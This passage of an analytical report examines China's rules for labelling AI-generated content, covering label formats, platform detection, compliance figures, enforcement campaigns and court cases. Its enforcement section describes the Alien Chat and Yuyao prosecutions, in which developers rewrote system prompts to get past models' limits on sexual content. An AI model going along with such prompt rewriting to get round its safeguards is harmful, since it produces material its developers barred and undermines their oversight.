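| Audio | Spoken words, or four beeps (short, long, short, short) | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Speech at normal speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute |
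| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture | Characters at least 5% as high as the shortest side, shown for at least two seconds |

The words in a visible label must include "AI" (or its Chinese equivalent) and either "generated" or "synthesised". "AI" alone is enough only in the corner mark for text, which Yu compares to the "TM" beside a trademark.

The four beeps spell "AI" in Morse code. They are meant for short recordings where a spoken notice would be intrusive. At the standard's reading speed, the six characters 人工智能生成 ("generated by artificial intelligence") take 2.25 to 3 seconds to say. The beeps can be quicker, but only listeners who know the signal will understand them.

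A chatbot can display a continuous notice beside its answers or elsewhere in the chat window instead of labeling each answer. But if it lets users download, copy or export the content, the resulting file must contain a visible label.

The standard requires a video label only at the beginning, although ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes labels as compulsory at both the beginning and the end. A two-second label covers about 3 per cent of a one-minute clip, and anyone can remove it by trimming the opening. The measures also call for a notice around the video player, but that notice is part of the website or app and is not saved with the file.

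### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a Chinese image generator for a realistic portrait of 1080 by 1920 pixels. The shortest side is 1080 pixels, so the minimum height of the label's characters is:

0.05 × 1080 = 54 pixels

On a phone screen seven centimetres wide, that is about 3.5 millimetres. At this size, the label "AI生成" would be roughly 160 pixels wide and cover about 0.4 per cent of the picture. The standard requires a legible font for image labels but, unlike its rules for text, does not mention colour. White characters on a pale sky could meet the size rule and still be hard to see, although the measures separately require the notice to be conspicuous.

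The provider must also write a record like this one into the file. The company and the content number are invented.

```json
{"AIGC":{
  "Label":"1",
  "ContentProducer":"001191110000XXXXXXXXXX10001",
  "ProduceID":"A7F3-000042",
  "ReservedCode1":"",
  "ContentPropagator":"001191110000XXXXXXXXXX10001",
  "PropagateID":"A7F3-000042",
  "ReservedCode2":""
}}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is AI-generated (1), possibly so (2) or suspected to be so (3) |
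| ContentProducer | The provider's name or code |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for this image |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the provider |
| ContentPropagator | The platform's name or code; at first, the provider's own |
| PropagateID | The platform's number for the image; at first, the provider's own |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

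Alibaba Cloud explains that the provider code starts with "00", the version of the coding rules. The next two digits show that the provider is an organisation and that its 18-character social credit code follows. After that code, "1" indicates a generation service and "0001" is the number of the service or model. The record has no field for the user's name or the date.

For pictures, the record normally goes into XMP, a common metadata format. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) summarises a guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee on where to put the record in six image formats, including JPEG and PNG.

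The two reserved fields matter because people can edit metadata with ordinary software. A provider can use its field for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. To be useful, the signature has to cover the picture as well as the record. Alibaba Cloud suggests a hash, or digital fingerprint, based on the provider's code and the content number. That alone would not stop someone from copying the entire record onto a different picture, because both numbers would still match. The standard lets providers choose the protection or leave the field empty.

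### What happens when the image reaches a platform

If the user posts the portrait on Xiaohongshu, the platform must check for a hidden label and add a notice beside the post based on what it finds. The results fall into three categories, which the data protection blog Inside Privacy (2025) calls confirmed, possible and suspected.

| Category | Evidence | What the notice tells viewers | Label value |
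|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| Possible | No hidden label, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | No hidden label or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

In each case, the platform must also write the category, its name or code, and its own content number into the file. For the portrait, "Label" stays at 1 and the producer's details remain, but Xiaohongshu's details replace the provider's in the two "propagator" fields.

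If someone later moves the image to Weibo, Weibo's details replace Xiaohongshu's. Yu says that recording every platform would make tracing easier but would cost too much to transmit and store. An investigator with the Weibo copy could therefore identify the provider and the last platform, but not any platforms in between.

The categories can produce odd results. If a user declares that a picture was made with AI, it gets a notice that it "may" be AI-generated. A picture with "AI生成" printed in its corner is only "suspected" of being AI-generated if it has no hidden label and the user declares nothing. This caution makes some sense, because anyone can print those words on a genuine photograph.

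Platforms add no notice when they find no evidence that a video is AI-generated, so viewers cannot take the absence of a notice as a sign that the video is real.

Qian writes that platforms must actively detect AI content, but Yu writes that the rules do not require this. I think the rules' wording supports Yu. A platform has to read the metadata and label anything it identifies as suspected AI content, but no article requires it to run a detector, let alone one of a given accuracy. Some platforms do so anyway. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that Douyin uses technical tools to find AI material that creators have not declared. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes services that can read the hidden label and look for traces of AI. The most advanced version for images can also look for partial edits.

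Detectors make mistakes, and the measures do not set out how an illustrator could challenge a "suspected" notice on a drawing she made by hand. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, criticises the lack of rules on remedies and calls for principles on handling wrong labels.

### App stores and users

An app store's check covers only the labelling documents. The measures do not require the store to generate a picture with the app and see whether a label appears.

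Users who publish AI content on a platform must declare it and label it with the platform's tool. China Daily reports that short-video platforms must also distinguish AI-generated content from fiction, marketing, reposts and personal opinion. People who film real events can choose "no label required", which viewers do not see.

Article 10 of the measures forbids anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The older deep synthesis provisions forbid people to remove labels by technical means, whatever their motive. A designer who crops off a label to fit a picture onto a poster might therefore break the older ban but not the newer one.

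### Getting a file without a visible label

A film studio might not want "AI生成" ("AI-generated") printed across a background it plans to edit into a scene. Article 9 lets the provider supply a copy without this visible label at the studio's request, if the service agreement makes the user's labelling duties and responsibility clear and the provider keeps logs, including who received the file, for at least six months.

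The exemption covers only the visible label. Article 9 does not lift the separate duty to put a hidden label in the metadata, so a platform should still recognise the file as confirmed AI content. According to the CAC's published answers, the user must also declare the AI content and add a visible label before publishing it.

Article 9 does not require users to give a reason for requesting a copy without a visible label, and companies offer such copies as a product. Qian found that ByteDance's Jimeng gives them to paying customers and puts a watermark on free users' content. Another ByteDance service, for making short dramas, directs users to a version without a visible label and explains the legal requirements.

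The exemption suits a studio that intends to follow the rules. But a fraudster can accept the same agreement and privately send the file without a visible label to a victim, who is unlikely to inspect the metadata.

### A real photograph with an AI-altered sky

ChinaTalk describes clips on Xiaohongshu with real hills or buildings but clouds that shift in an obviously artificial way. The editing tool's provider must add a hidden label to such clips, because Article 16 covers editing and the deep synthesis provisions expressly include AI image enhancement and repair.

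A photograph edited with AI needs a visible label if the edit significantly alters the content and could mislead people. Making a grey sky blue in a holiday picture probably does neither, while adding a column of smoke above a chemical plant clearly does both. The rules don't set a percentage of altered pixels above which a label is required. Such a threshold would work badly, since a small plume of smoke can mislead people more than an entirely new sky.

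The hidden label's values of 1, 2 and 3 record how certain the AI origin is, not how much of the picture AI made. A real street with an artificial sky gets the same "1" as an entirely invented street. By contrast, *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026) stresses that viewers need to understand the extent to which AI created or modified something. C2PA is an industry group that sets a voluntary standard for recording the origin of files.

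### Prose that AI has polished

The rules on text also cover editing. The deep synthesis provisions include tools that change a text's style, and Article 17 covers writing services that imitate a person. A tool that turns rough notes into a fluent restaurant review therefore probably needs to label the result, while one that corrects two commas probably does not, because readers would not be misled about who wrote the review. Much ordinary writing falls between these cases, and the rules do not define where the labeling requirement begins.

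Hidden labels are little help for pasted text. A document can hold a label in its metadata, but if a user pastes an AI-written review from it into a post, the metadata is lost. The platform then has to rely on the user's declaration, on any visible label left in the text, or on a guess from the style.

### A screenshot of a labelled image

A screenshot keeps the visible label but loses the hidden one, because it is a new file without the original's metadata. Qian notes that converting a file or exporting it from editing software can also strip the hidden label.

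Xiaohongshu would label the same portrait differently depending on how it was posted. The original would be confirmed AI content. A screenshot of it would be possible AI content if the user declared it, and suspected AI content if the user did not but the platform detected the words in the corner. If the user also cropped out the words and the platform found no other traces of AI, the post would have no notice.

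### A clip made with a foreign tool

An overseas company that does not serve mainland China has no reason to write a Chinese "AIGC" record into its files. ChinaTalk found in early 2026 that videos made with OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese social media but lacked compatible metadata.

Anyone who posts such a clip in China must still declare it, which would place it in the "possible" category. Without a declaration, the platform must add a notice only if it detects a visible label or other signs of AI. A foreign record of origin in C2PA's format might count as one of those signs, but it is not the hidden label the Chinese standard defines. Yu says officials plan to work on mutual recognition of hidden labels between platforms, but does not say whether this would include foreign formats.

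### What a perfect hidden label would prove

If every Chinese provider wrote hidden labels correctly and nobody removed or forged them, a label would prove which provider's service had generated or edited a file, but not who had used the service.

The label would not show whether the content was true. An animated road-safety film and the fake car crash from Shangqiu would both have the value "1". Real footage of an old flood, reposted as if it showed today's weather, would have no AI label because no AI was involved. The label also would not show whether a person in a video had agreed to appear in it.

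A missing label would prove little about a video's origin, because the video could be a genuine recording or made with a tool outside the Chinese system.

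## Whether AI content is labelled in practice

Chinese AI companies label a huge amount of their output, but people who browse Chinese social media still regularly come across AI videos with no label. A label can be lost when a video is passed between several people or companies before viewers see it, and counts of labelled content don't show how much is unlabelled.

### What 597 billion labels measure

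On 1 September 2026, a year after the labelling measures took effect, Beijing's internet regulator published compliance figures for the city. MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026) reports that 68 large technology companies there had adopted both visible and hidden labels. They had labelled 597 billion items when they were generated and more than 800 million during distribution, when platforms add their notices. The regulator also said that platforms could largely recognise one another's labels, which matters because a hidden label written by Baidu works on Douyin only if Douyin's software can read it.

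Over a year, 597 billion labels would average about 1.6 billion a day, roughly the scale of AI use in Beijing. The Beijing government put requests to the city's leading models at 746 million a day in January 2026, and 新京报's *北京头部模型注册用户超20亿 日均调用量超14亿次* (2026) put them at more than 1.4 billion in July. Even at July's rate, the models would receive only about 511 billion requests in a year, so the regulator may have counted several items for some requests or included smaller services. Most of the labelled items are probably chatbot answers that only one person read.

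The total also doesn't show what share of AI content was labelled, because we don't know how much the 68 companies generated. They labelled 99.5 per cent of it if they generated 600 billion items, but only half if they generated 1.2 trillion. We can't tell how many labels were still in place when the content reached a viewer, or how many were on the realistic faces and voices that matter most for fraud. The figures are for Beijing, so they presumably leave out companies such as Xiaohongshu in Shanghai and DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

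The 800 million labels added during distribution, about 2.2 million a day, are closer to what viewers see. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Qian puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day, so even if all of these labels were on videos, they would cover less than 2 per cent of uploads. Most uploads may be ordinary footage, and many go to companies outside Beijing, so the low share does not mean that platforms missed the other AI videos. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many of the uploads were AI-generated.

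### Providers that can comply without a visible label

When the rules took effect, several companies announced the changes they had made. According to Caixin Global, Zhipu AI's chatbot began adding a disclaimer to any text that users copied from it, which labels the pasted text as long as the user leaves the disclaimer in. SenseTime marked its digital humans as AI-generated and gave business partners tools to label their own products.

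Ten months later, Qian found that providers label their output but commercial interests affect how they do it. A watermark advertises the product, but customers who want to use a picture professionally prefer it without one. Jimeng, for example, reserves unmarked output for paying customers. The overseas version of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 leaves the visible mark off by default.

Neither practice necessarily breaks Chinese law. Article 9 of the labelling measures allows unmarked copies under certain conditions, and the rules do not cover the overseas service, although people in mainland China can still access it and post the results domestically. So a provider can comply fully while its videos circulate without a visible label.

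China Youth Daily's *“虚拟专家”批量上线，谁在隐藏AI标识* (2026), an investigation into AI "experts" in advertisements, shows a video tool that gives users the option to "hide AI label" when they export a file. The article also describes a young man in Beijing who bought protein powder after watching a self-described university expert recommend it in an advertisement. The advertisement included detailed certificates, but the powder he received was of very poor quality.

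An export option like that may be lawful if the provider meets Article 9's conditions. China Consumer News' *斩断AI隐标背后的灰色利益链* (2026) calls the concealment of AI labels a deliberately designed business that spans content production, platforms and private sales channels. It is an opinion piece, so it is better evidence of concern about the practice than of how common it is.

### What people found on the platforms

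Since May 2026, the CAC has required video platforms to make everyone who uploads a short video choose one of six tags, such as AI-generated content, marketing or "no label required". CCTV News reporters tested this on 12 platforms about a month later (*六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). Ten of them, including Douyin, Xiaohongshu and Weibo, required a tag. The shopping site JD.com and Baidu's publishing service, Baijiahao, let the reporters post without one, although both had been part of a trial that began in March.

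This is a useful test of the upload form, but it can't show whether people fill it in honestly. Someone with an AI video can still choose "no label required". If a platform accepts only one tag per video, the maker of an AI advertisement could truthfully choose "marketing" instead of an AI label.

In February 2026, ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on the platforms, including ancient towns that do not exist and subtly distorted views of real places in China. The writer's mother sometimes sent him such clips and asked whether he had been there.

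In early June, Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels. By then, regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts in one crackdown on unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), and had started another.

In September, state broadcaster CCTV News' *这些科普短视频里的“专家”，可能是假的！* (2026) similarly found that many AI videos were unlabelled and that some labels were hard to read. In an advertisement for a cleaning product, the label was small and pale and sat at the bottom of the picture. Other videos showed a "traffic policeman" at a crash scene selling a tool for breaking car windows, and "monks" who shared wisdom before promoting health products.

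ChinaTalk, Qian and CCTV don't say how many videos they watched, and none of them chose videos at random, so what they saw can't show what percentage of AI videos are unlabelled. The observations could understate the problem, because people miss good fakes, or overstate it, because recommendation systems show more AI videos to people who linger over them. Still, all three found unlabelled videos without much trouble, at different times over seven months, which would be unlikely if compliance were close to full.

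A better audit would start with videos whose origin the auditor knows. Researchers could make 200 AI clips, upload them without declaring them, and count how many the platform labelled within a day. If it labelled 120, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, give or take about 7 points. The researchers would need permission from the regulator, because posting undeclared AI content breaks the rules. The result would apply only to the tools they used, so they should use both Chinese and foreign ones. Some of the clips should be real footage with small AI edits.

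### How well detectors work

If a file's hidden label is intact, the platform only has to read the label. But labels can be removed, and Qian describes a thriving trade in removing them. Without a label or an honest declaration, platforms have to rely on human reviewers and detectors, programs trained to tell AI content from human work.

The accuracy figures that Qian cites from other research vary greatly with the material:

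| Material | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images made entirely by AI | 91% for commercial detectors |
| Genuine images with AI edits in one part | 55% for the same detectors |
| Images from a newer model than the detector was trained on | Up to 40 percentage points lower |
| Compressed or otherwise altered images | Lower again |

If half the images in a test are genuine, guessing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 55 per cent would be little better. Yet partly edited pictures, such as the chemical plant with added smoke, can be among the most misleading. Compression is a problem because platforms and messaging apps routinely compress the images people send.

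A detector's accuracy in a test does not reliably predict its accuracy on a platform. Detectors learn only the differences between human and machine work that exist at the time of training, and those differences may shrink as generators improve. Developers therefore have to keep retraining them.

CCTV's reporters took some of their suspect videos to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Its software estimated a 96 per cent chance that AI had made one of them, and a second detection engine also flagged it as AI-made. The figure applies only to that clip, which the reporters had picked because it looked wrong. Judging how reliable such a score is would require knowing how often the software gives it to genuine footage.

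Qian says the rules lack a basic metric, a binding minimum for detection accuracy, and that the regulator's non-binding guidance on detection is vague. She adds that the EU's code of practice on labelling mentions error rates but sets no numerical limits either.

### Nine million posts a day

Xiaohongshu receives more than 9 million posts a day, according to Qian. At that volume, even a good detector makes a lot of mistakes. Suppose that AI made a share *s* of *N* posts, and that none of the AI posts has a label or a declaration. The detector catches a share *d* of them, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the posts that people made themselves. Then:

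AI posts missed = *N* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

Human posts wrongly flagged = *N* × (1 − *s*) × *f*

The values of *s*, *d* and *f* below are assumptions, and *N* is 9 million. The detection rates in the first two rows are loosely based on the figures for fully and partly AI-made images.

| Assumptions | AI posts missed | Human posts wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% AI, 90% caught, 2% false flags | 90,000 | 162,000 | 83% |
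| 10% AI, 55% caught, 2% false flags | 405,000 | 162,000 | 75% |
| 2% AI, 90% caught, 2% false flags | 18,000 | 176,400 | 48% |
| 10% AI, 60% caught, 0.1% false flags | 360,000 | 8,100 | 99% |

The detector is as good in the third row as in the first, but more than half of its flags are wrong because AI posts are rarer. Its small error rate on millions of human posts produces more flags than the AI posts do. A platform can reduce false accusations by setting its detector to flag only the most obvious cases, as in the last row, but it then misses four times as many AI posts as in the first row.

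Human reviewers can correct some of the errors. Qian reports that Xiaohongshu claims to have a "huge human reviewer group". Under the first row's assumptions, the group would have to check 972,000 flagged posts a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take 8,100 hours, or a little over 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Thirty seconds may be enough to spot an obvious error in an image, such as an extra finger, but probably not to judge whether AI wrote a well-written paragraph.

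The example overstates the burden in one respect, because many AI posts carry a hidden label or an honest declaration, and the platform can handle those easily. The detector is then left with the posts that are hardest to identify.

### Writers and artists under suspicion

Voice of China's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports that a Chinese platform hid a user's short written answer and barred him from posting for a day because it had decided that the answer contained undeclared AI content. The user, whom the report calls Xiao Tang, said that he had written it himself. When his appeal failed, he sued in the Beijing Internet Court.

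The platform told the court that software had flagged the answer and a person had confirmed the finding. It refused to explain how the software worked, saying this involved technical secrets. Normally the person who makes a claim has to prove it, and a writer might do so with drafts, but the judges thought it unreasonable to expect drafts of a short answer typed on the spot. Since the platform controlled the algorithm and its results, the platform had to justify them.

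It had not, so the court found it in breach of contract and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the record of the violation. The court did not need to establish who or what had written the text. It accepted that platforms may check for AI content, as long as they have a reasonable basis for their actions and explain them in terms users can understand. It also recommended convenient appeals and proportionate penalties.

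Users can thus challenge a wrong label in at least one way under contract law, though the labelling measures themselves give them none. But few people will go to court over a one-day ban, and a platform can make many such mistakes before anyone sues.

Qian reports that many users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that their own writing is wrongly flagged as AI-generated, often when they had followed a popular template. This is a plausible weakness, because formulaic writing has the regular phrasing that detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. Digital artists constantly struggle with notices that their work "may contain AI", and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that it doesn't.

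Even a cautious notice can hurt an artist's income, because clients pay for original work and may read "may contain AI" as an accusation. Livestreaming is a lot of work to prove that one picture is human-made, and it can't help with work finished before the dispute. Mistaken flags may also weaken the labelling system. Qian argues that they give honest people a reason to look for ways to evade detectors, and that these techniques then make detection harder for everyone.

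### Business interest or law?

Qian argues that the labelling users see depends more on each platform's business interest than on the labelling measures. Her main example is Xiaohongshu, whose appeal depends on users believing they are talking to other people. Between January and April 2026, it dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, which she considers well beyond what the state requires. A platform that earns money from any kind of traffic may have less reason to check content closely.

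ChinaTalk points to competition between platforms. If one labels strictly and its rivals don't, creators and viewers may leave, so no platform wants to be the strictest. The state also has mixed motives, because it promotes AI video as a source of growth in online shopping and entertainment. ChinaTalk also found that AI clips mocking foreign rivals circulate without much trouble, including fake live footage of American soldiers arresting the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. If officials tolerate some unlabelled videos because they suit the government, a platform may be lenient as much because it expects the regulator not to object as because strict labelling would hurt its business.

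The Xiaohongshu figures are weaker evidence about labelling than they look, because removing a fake account is a different task from labelling a video. More than 800,000 of the million cases were accounts that AI ran automatically, and nearly 150,000 were fake posts made with AI. Qian and ChinaTalk also found plenty of unlabelled AI content on Xiaohongshu, among other platforms, so its strong business interest has not solved the problem.

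The law changed what platforms built. Major companies announced new labelling functions just before the measures took effect, and ten of the 12 platforms that CCTV tested had the six compulsory tags within about a month of the order. A change in commercial interests is unlikely to explain why these platforms all acted in the same weeks.

The evidence fits a narrower claim, that the law determines which functions a platform has and business interest affects how hard the platform looks for undeclared content. The law is most specific about things an inspector can see on a screen, such as an upload form, and leaves detection largely to the company. Researchers could test this claim by uploading the same undeclared clips to several platforms subject to the same rules. If business interest matters most, detection rates should differ widely.

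### Whether labels change what viewers believe

In October 2026, a series of accounts showed an AI-generated boy called Xiaohai, who wept to the camera about growing up poor with a single parent. Older viewers were moved and bought the goods he was selling, and one took a train alone to visit him. Workers' Daily's *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026) reports that the accounts carried the required AI label, and that some platforms had also advised viewers to treat the content with caution.

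The newspaper's commentary suggests that some viewers overlooked the small print and that others did not know what "AI-generated" meant. In the newspaper's view, the label had come to make fraud look compliant. The case shows that a correct label can fail with the people who most need it, but not how many other viewers saw the label and scrolled on, because the news would not have covered them.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People who saw a news headline labelled as AI-generated thought it less accurate and were less willing to share it than people who saw no label. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

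However, the AI label reduced trust in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them. Participants tended to assume that "AI-generated" meant written entirely by AI, without human supervision. This suggests that a label harms writers whose work a platform has wrongly flagged, and that it would help fraud victims a little if they noticed it. But reading a headline in a survey is very different from watching a weeping child on a phone, and Chinese viewers who see AI labels every day may react differently.

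Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* with fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels. In an experiment with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in those headlines. But people who saw the warnings rated the false headlines without them as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. They apparently took a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the story. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the same pattern appeared in what they would consider sharing.

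The same inference would be reasonable on a platform that labels most AI content. In the first row of the Xiaohongshu example, 10 per cent of all posts are AI-made, but only about 1.1 per cent of the posts without a flag are. A viewer who assumes that an unlabelled post is not AI-made will usually be right. But the AI-made posts that go unlabelled will include the videos whose makers worked hardest to avoid a label, and those makers are more likely than most to be selling something that doesn't exist.

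In the second experiment, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing mark no longer suggested that a story had passed a check. Chinese platforms have no equivalent mark for genuine footage. Viewers can't see the "no label required" tag, and nobody has to verify it before the video is posted.

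## Enforcement: penalties, campaigns and what the official counts mean

A Chinese AI company that leaves off labels, skips a filing or fails to verify its users' identities is more likely to get a warning than a fine. Courts have sent AI developers to prison, but for producing pornography rather than for these violations.

### From a summons to prison

The table lists the main sanctions in rough order of severity.

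| Sanction | What officials do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | Call in managers and tell them what to fix | General supervisory power, with no fine attached |
| Order to correct | Set a deadline, often with a warning or public criticism | Interim Measures, recommendation-algorithm provisions, Cybersecurity Law |
| Removal from app stores | Have stores stop offering the app | Deep synthesis provisions |
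| Suspension | Halt new sign-ups, updates or the whole service | Interim Measures, deep synthesis provisions, Cybersecurity Law |
| Fine | Charge the company, and sometimes its staff | Recommendation-algorithm provisions, Cybersecurity Law |
| Prosecution | Police investigate and prosecutors bring charges | Criminal Law |

The size of a fine depends on which duty the company broke.

| Breach | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for responsible staff (yuan) |
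|---|---|---|
| No algorithm filing, if the company refuses to correct this or the case is serious | 10,000 to 100,000 | None set |
| No identity checks, on the same conditions | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Failing to stop banned content | 50,000 to 500,000 (optional) | None set |
| The same, if the company refuses to correct this or the case is serious | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
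| The same, with especially serious effects | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

The last three rows come from amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026. The amendments raised the maximum fine for failing to stop banned content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). They also added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks but sets no penalty.

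The Interim Measures set no fine of their own for launching without a model filing. Where no other law applies, officials can warn the company and then suspend its service. The labelling measures leave penalties to other laws. The heaviest fines are therefore for content a service allows, such as a fraudulent advertisement or a banned political post, rather than for a missing filing or label.

### The CAC and the police

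The CAC can summon, warn and fine companies and have platforms close accounts, but it cannot arrest anyone. The police can detain a person without trial for up to ten days for spreading a rumour. They also investigate crimes, which prosecutors take to court.

If a man posted an AI video of a flood that never happened, the CAC would ask the platform why it had not labelled or removed the video, and the platform would probably close his account. The police would look for the man. Each authority can act without waiting for the other, so he could lose his account without any contact with the police, or spend a week in detention while the platform is not penalised.

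The division is not strict, because the police also inspect AI companies.

### Services that had not filed

The CAC listed failure to file first among the targets of the campaign against AI abuses it began in April 2026. In its July notice, which Xinhua carried, it did not say how many of the 14,000 AI products it had acted against were unfiled. It named no company penalised for failing to file and reported no fines.

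The clearest published penalty is still removal from an app store, as happened to nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023. In 2026, Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its store, according to the same notice. That is a little surprising, since the deep synthesis provisions had required stores to check filings for more than three years, though Huawei may have had a more general check before.

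Lawyers at the firm Fangda think an unfiled service is most likely to be caught if it has many users or produces illegal content. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) add in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC reviews products more cautiously if they rely on services hosted abroad, which often lack the controls that Chinese law requires. If inspectors are short of time, it makes sense for them to look at large services first. But a voice-cloning tool with 500 customers could do a lot of damage through fraud without its size drawing their attention.

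### ByteDance's missing labels

On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced that ByteDance's video editor Jianying, AI character chat app Maoxiang, and image and video generator Jimeng had broken the labelling rules. Officials summoned the companies, ordered them to correct the failures, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations*. The CAC did not disclose those penalties.

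The case shows that even one of China's largest technology companies can face public criticism over labels. It gives other companies less guidance, because the published finding was only that the three services had not properly carried out the labelling requirements. They could not learn from it whether the visible labels were too faint or the hidden ones were missing.

ByteDance kept expanding its video business after the order. Three months later, it released Seedance 2.5, a new version of its video model, according to the technology news site DoNews. Qian still found Jimeng supplying unmarked files to paying customers that summer, though this can be lawful.

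### The Alien Chat prosecution

The developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, went to prison because of what the app wrote to its users. The first court found that they had connected it to an overseas language model and rewritten its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to get past the model's limits on sexual content. They launched the app in June 2023. It gained 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and took in 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to 紫牛新闻.

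Police detained the two defendants in April 2024 after a user complained. The police then examined 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users. They classed 3,618 chats (29 per cent) as obscene and found at least one such chat for 141 of the 150 users.

In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai sentenced one defendant to four years and the other to a year and a half. Both appealed. The appeal court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 to seek expert opinions on the technology, as The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reported. It held a second hearing in May and upheld both sentences in its final judgment on 3 December 2026.

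The offence did change. 新京报 traced how officials had described the main defendant's conduct at each stage:

| Stage | Suspected or proven offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain him | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating it; illegal use of networks |
| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing it; illegal use of networks |
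| Prosecutors charge him | Disseminating it |
| First court convicts him | Producing it |
| Appeal court convicts him | Producing and disseminating it |

Neither word fits a chatbot well, because the developers did not write the chats and each chat went only to the user who had asked for it. The first court settled on "producing" largely because the developers had rewritten the prompts.

The reported reasoning in the judgments does not support Yin and colleagues' use of the prosecution to illustrate the risk of running an unfiled service. Neither 新京报 nor 紫牛新闻 mentions a missing filing or security assessment in its account of the judgments, and the crime does not depend on either. Developers who filed a chatbot and then rewrote its prompts to produce pornography could face the same charge.

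A fine for the missing algorithm filing would also have mattered much less to them. The maximum was 100,000 yuan, or about eight days' income for the app, which earned about 12,000 yuan a day over roughly ten months.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, used similar reasoning in another case, according to a Legal Daily report carried by Xinhua. A former programmer at a large games company, surnamed Zheng, and five others had bypassed a model's safety limits and sold sexual chats and pictures. Customers made more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 moving ones, but the business took in only $24,000. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a system the defendants had built, which gave the defendants real control over the output. It sentenced all six to prison, for terms ranging from three years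 and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

Zheng's service ran on an overseas platform, but Chinese police could still reach the people behind it. A fraud gang based abroad would be beyond their reach. Both prosecutions also concerned material that customers had asked for, so they are poor evidence of how China punishes fraud or deepfakes of real people.

The Yuyao judge warned that AI can generate huge numbers of pictures at a click, and said courts should allow for such inflated counts when sentencing. Similar caution applies to the CAC's campaign totals.

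### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), each focused on one subject for a few weeks or months. The table covers the main AI campaigns, and some smaller ones appear in a list of related headlines below 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

| Dates | Scope | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | AI misuse, phase one: unfiled services, illegal tools, weak labelling | 3,500 AI products, 960,000 items, 3,700 accounts |
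| Late 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures in sales livestreams | |
| Early 2026 | False information without an AI label | 13,421 accounts |
| Early 2026 | AI remakes of existing works | 23,000 videos, over 100 accounts |
| April to July 2026 | AI abuses, phase one: missing filings, weak safeguards, poisoned training data, missing labels | 14,000 AI products, 6 million items, 26,000 accounts, 1,300 goods for sale, 9 datasets |
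| July to September 2026 | AI abuses, phase two: false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, automated accounts | 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, 2,400 websites and apps |
| Reported in November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures to sell goods or gain followers | 47,000 items, 3,961 accounts |

The CAC called the phase two totals cumulative, but they cannot include phase one, because the phase two total of 5.61 million items is lower than the 6 million reported for phase one. Together, the two phases total about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts in roughly five months.

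The fall from 14,000 products to 2,400 probably does not mean that companies reformed. Phase one counted AI agents along with websites and apps. Users can set up an agent, such as a chatbot with a particular character, on someone else's platform in minutes, so one company may account for hundreds. Phase two also had different targets.

An "item" is just as loosely defined. The cases in the CAC's September notice, carried by Xinhua, included invented disasters, a version of *Journey to the West* with absurd new plots, fake pictures of celebrities kissing, and chatbots that produced sexual content. The CAC gave no separate totals, so readers cannot exclude the items that were merely in bad taste or tell how many involved fraud or politics.

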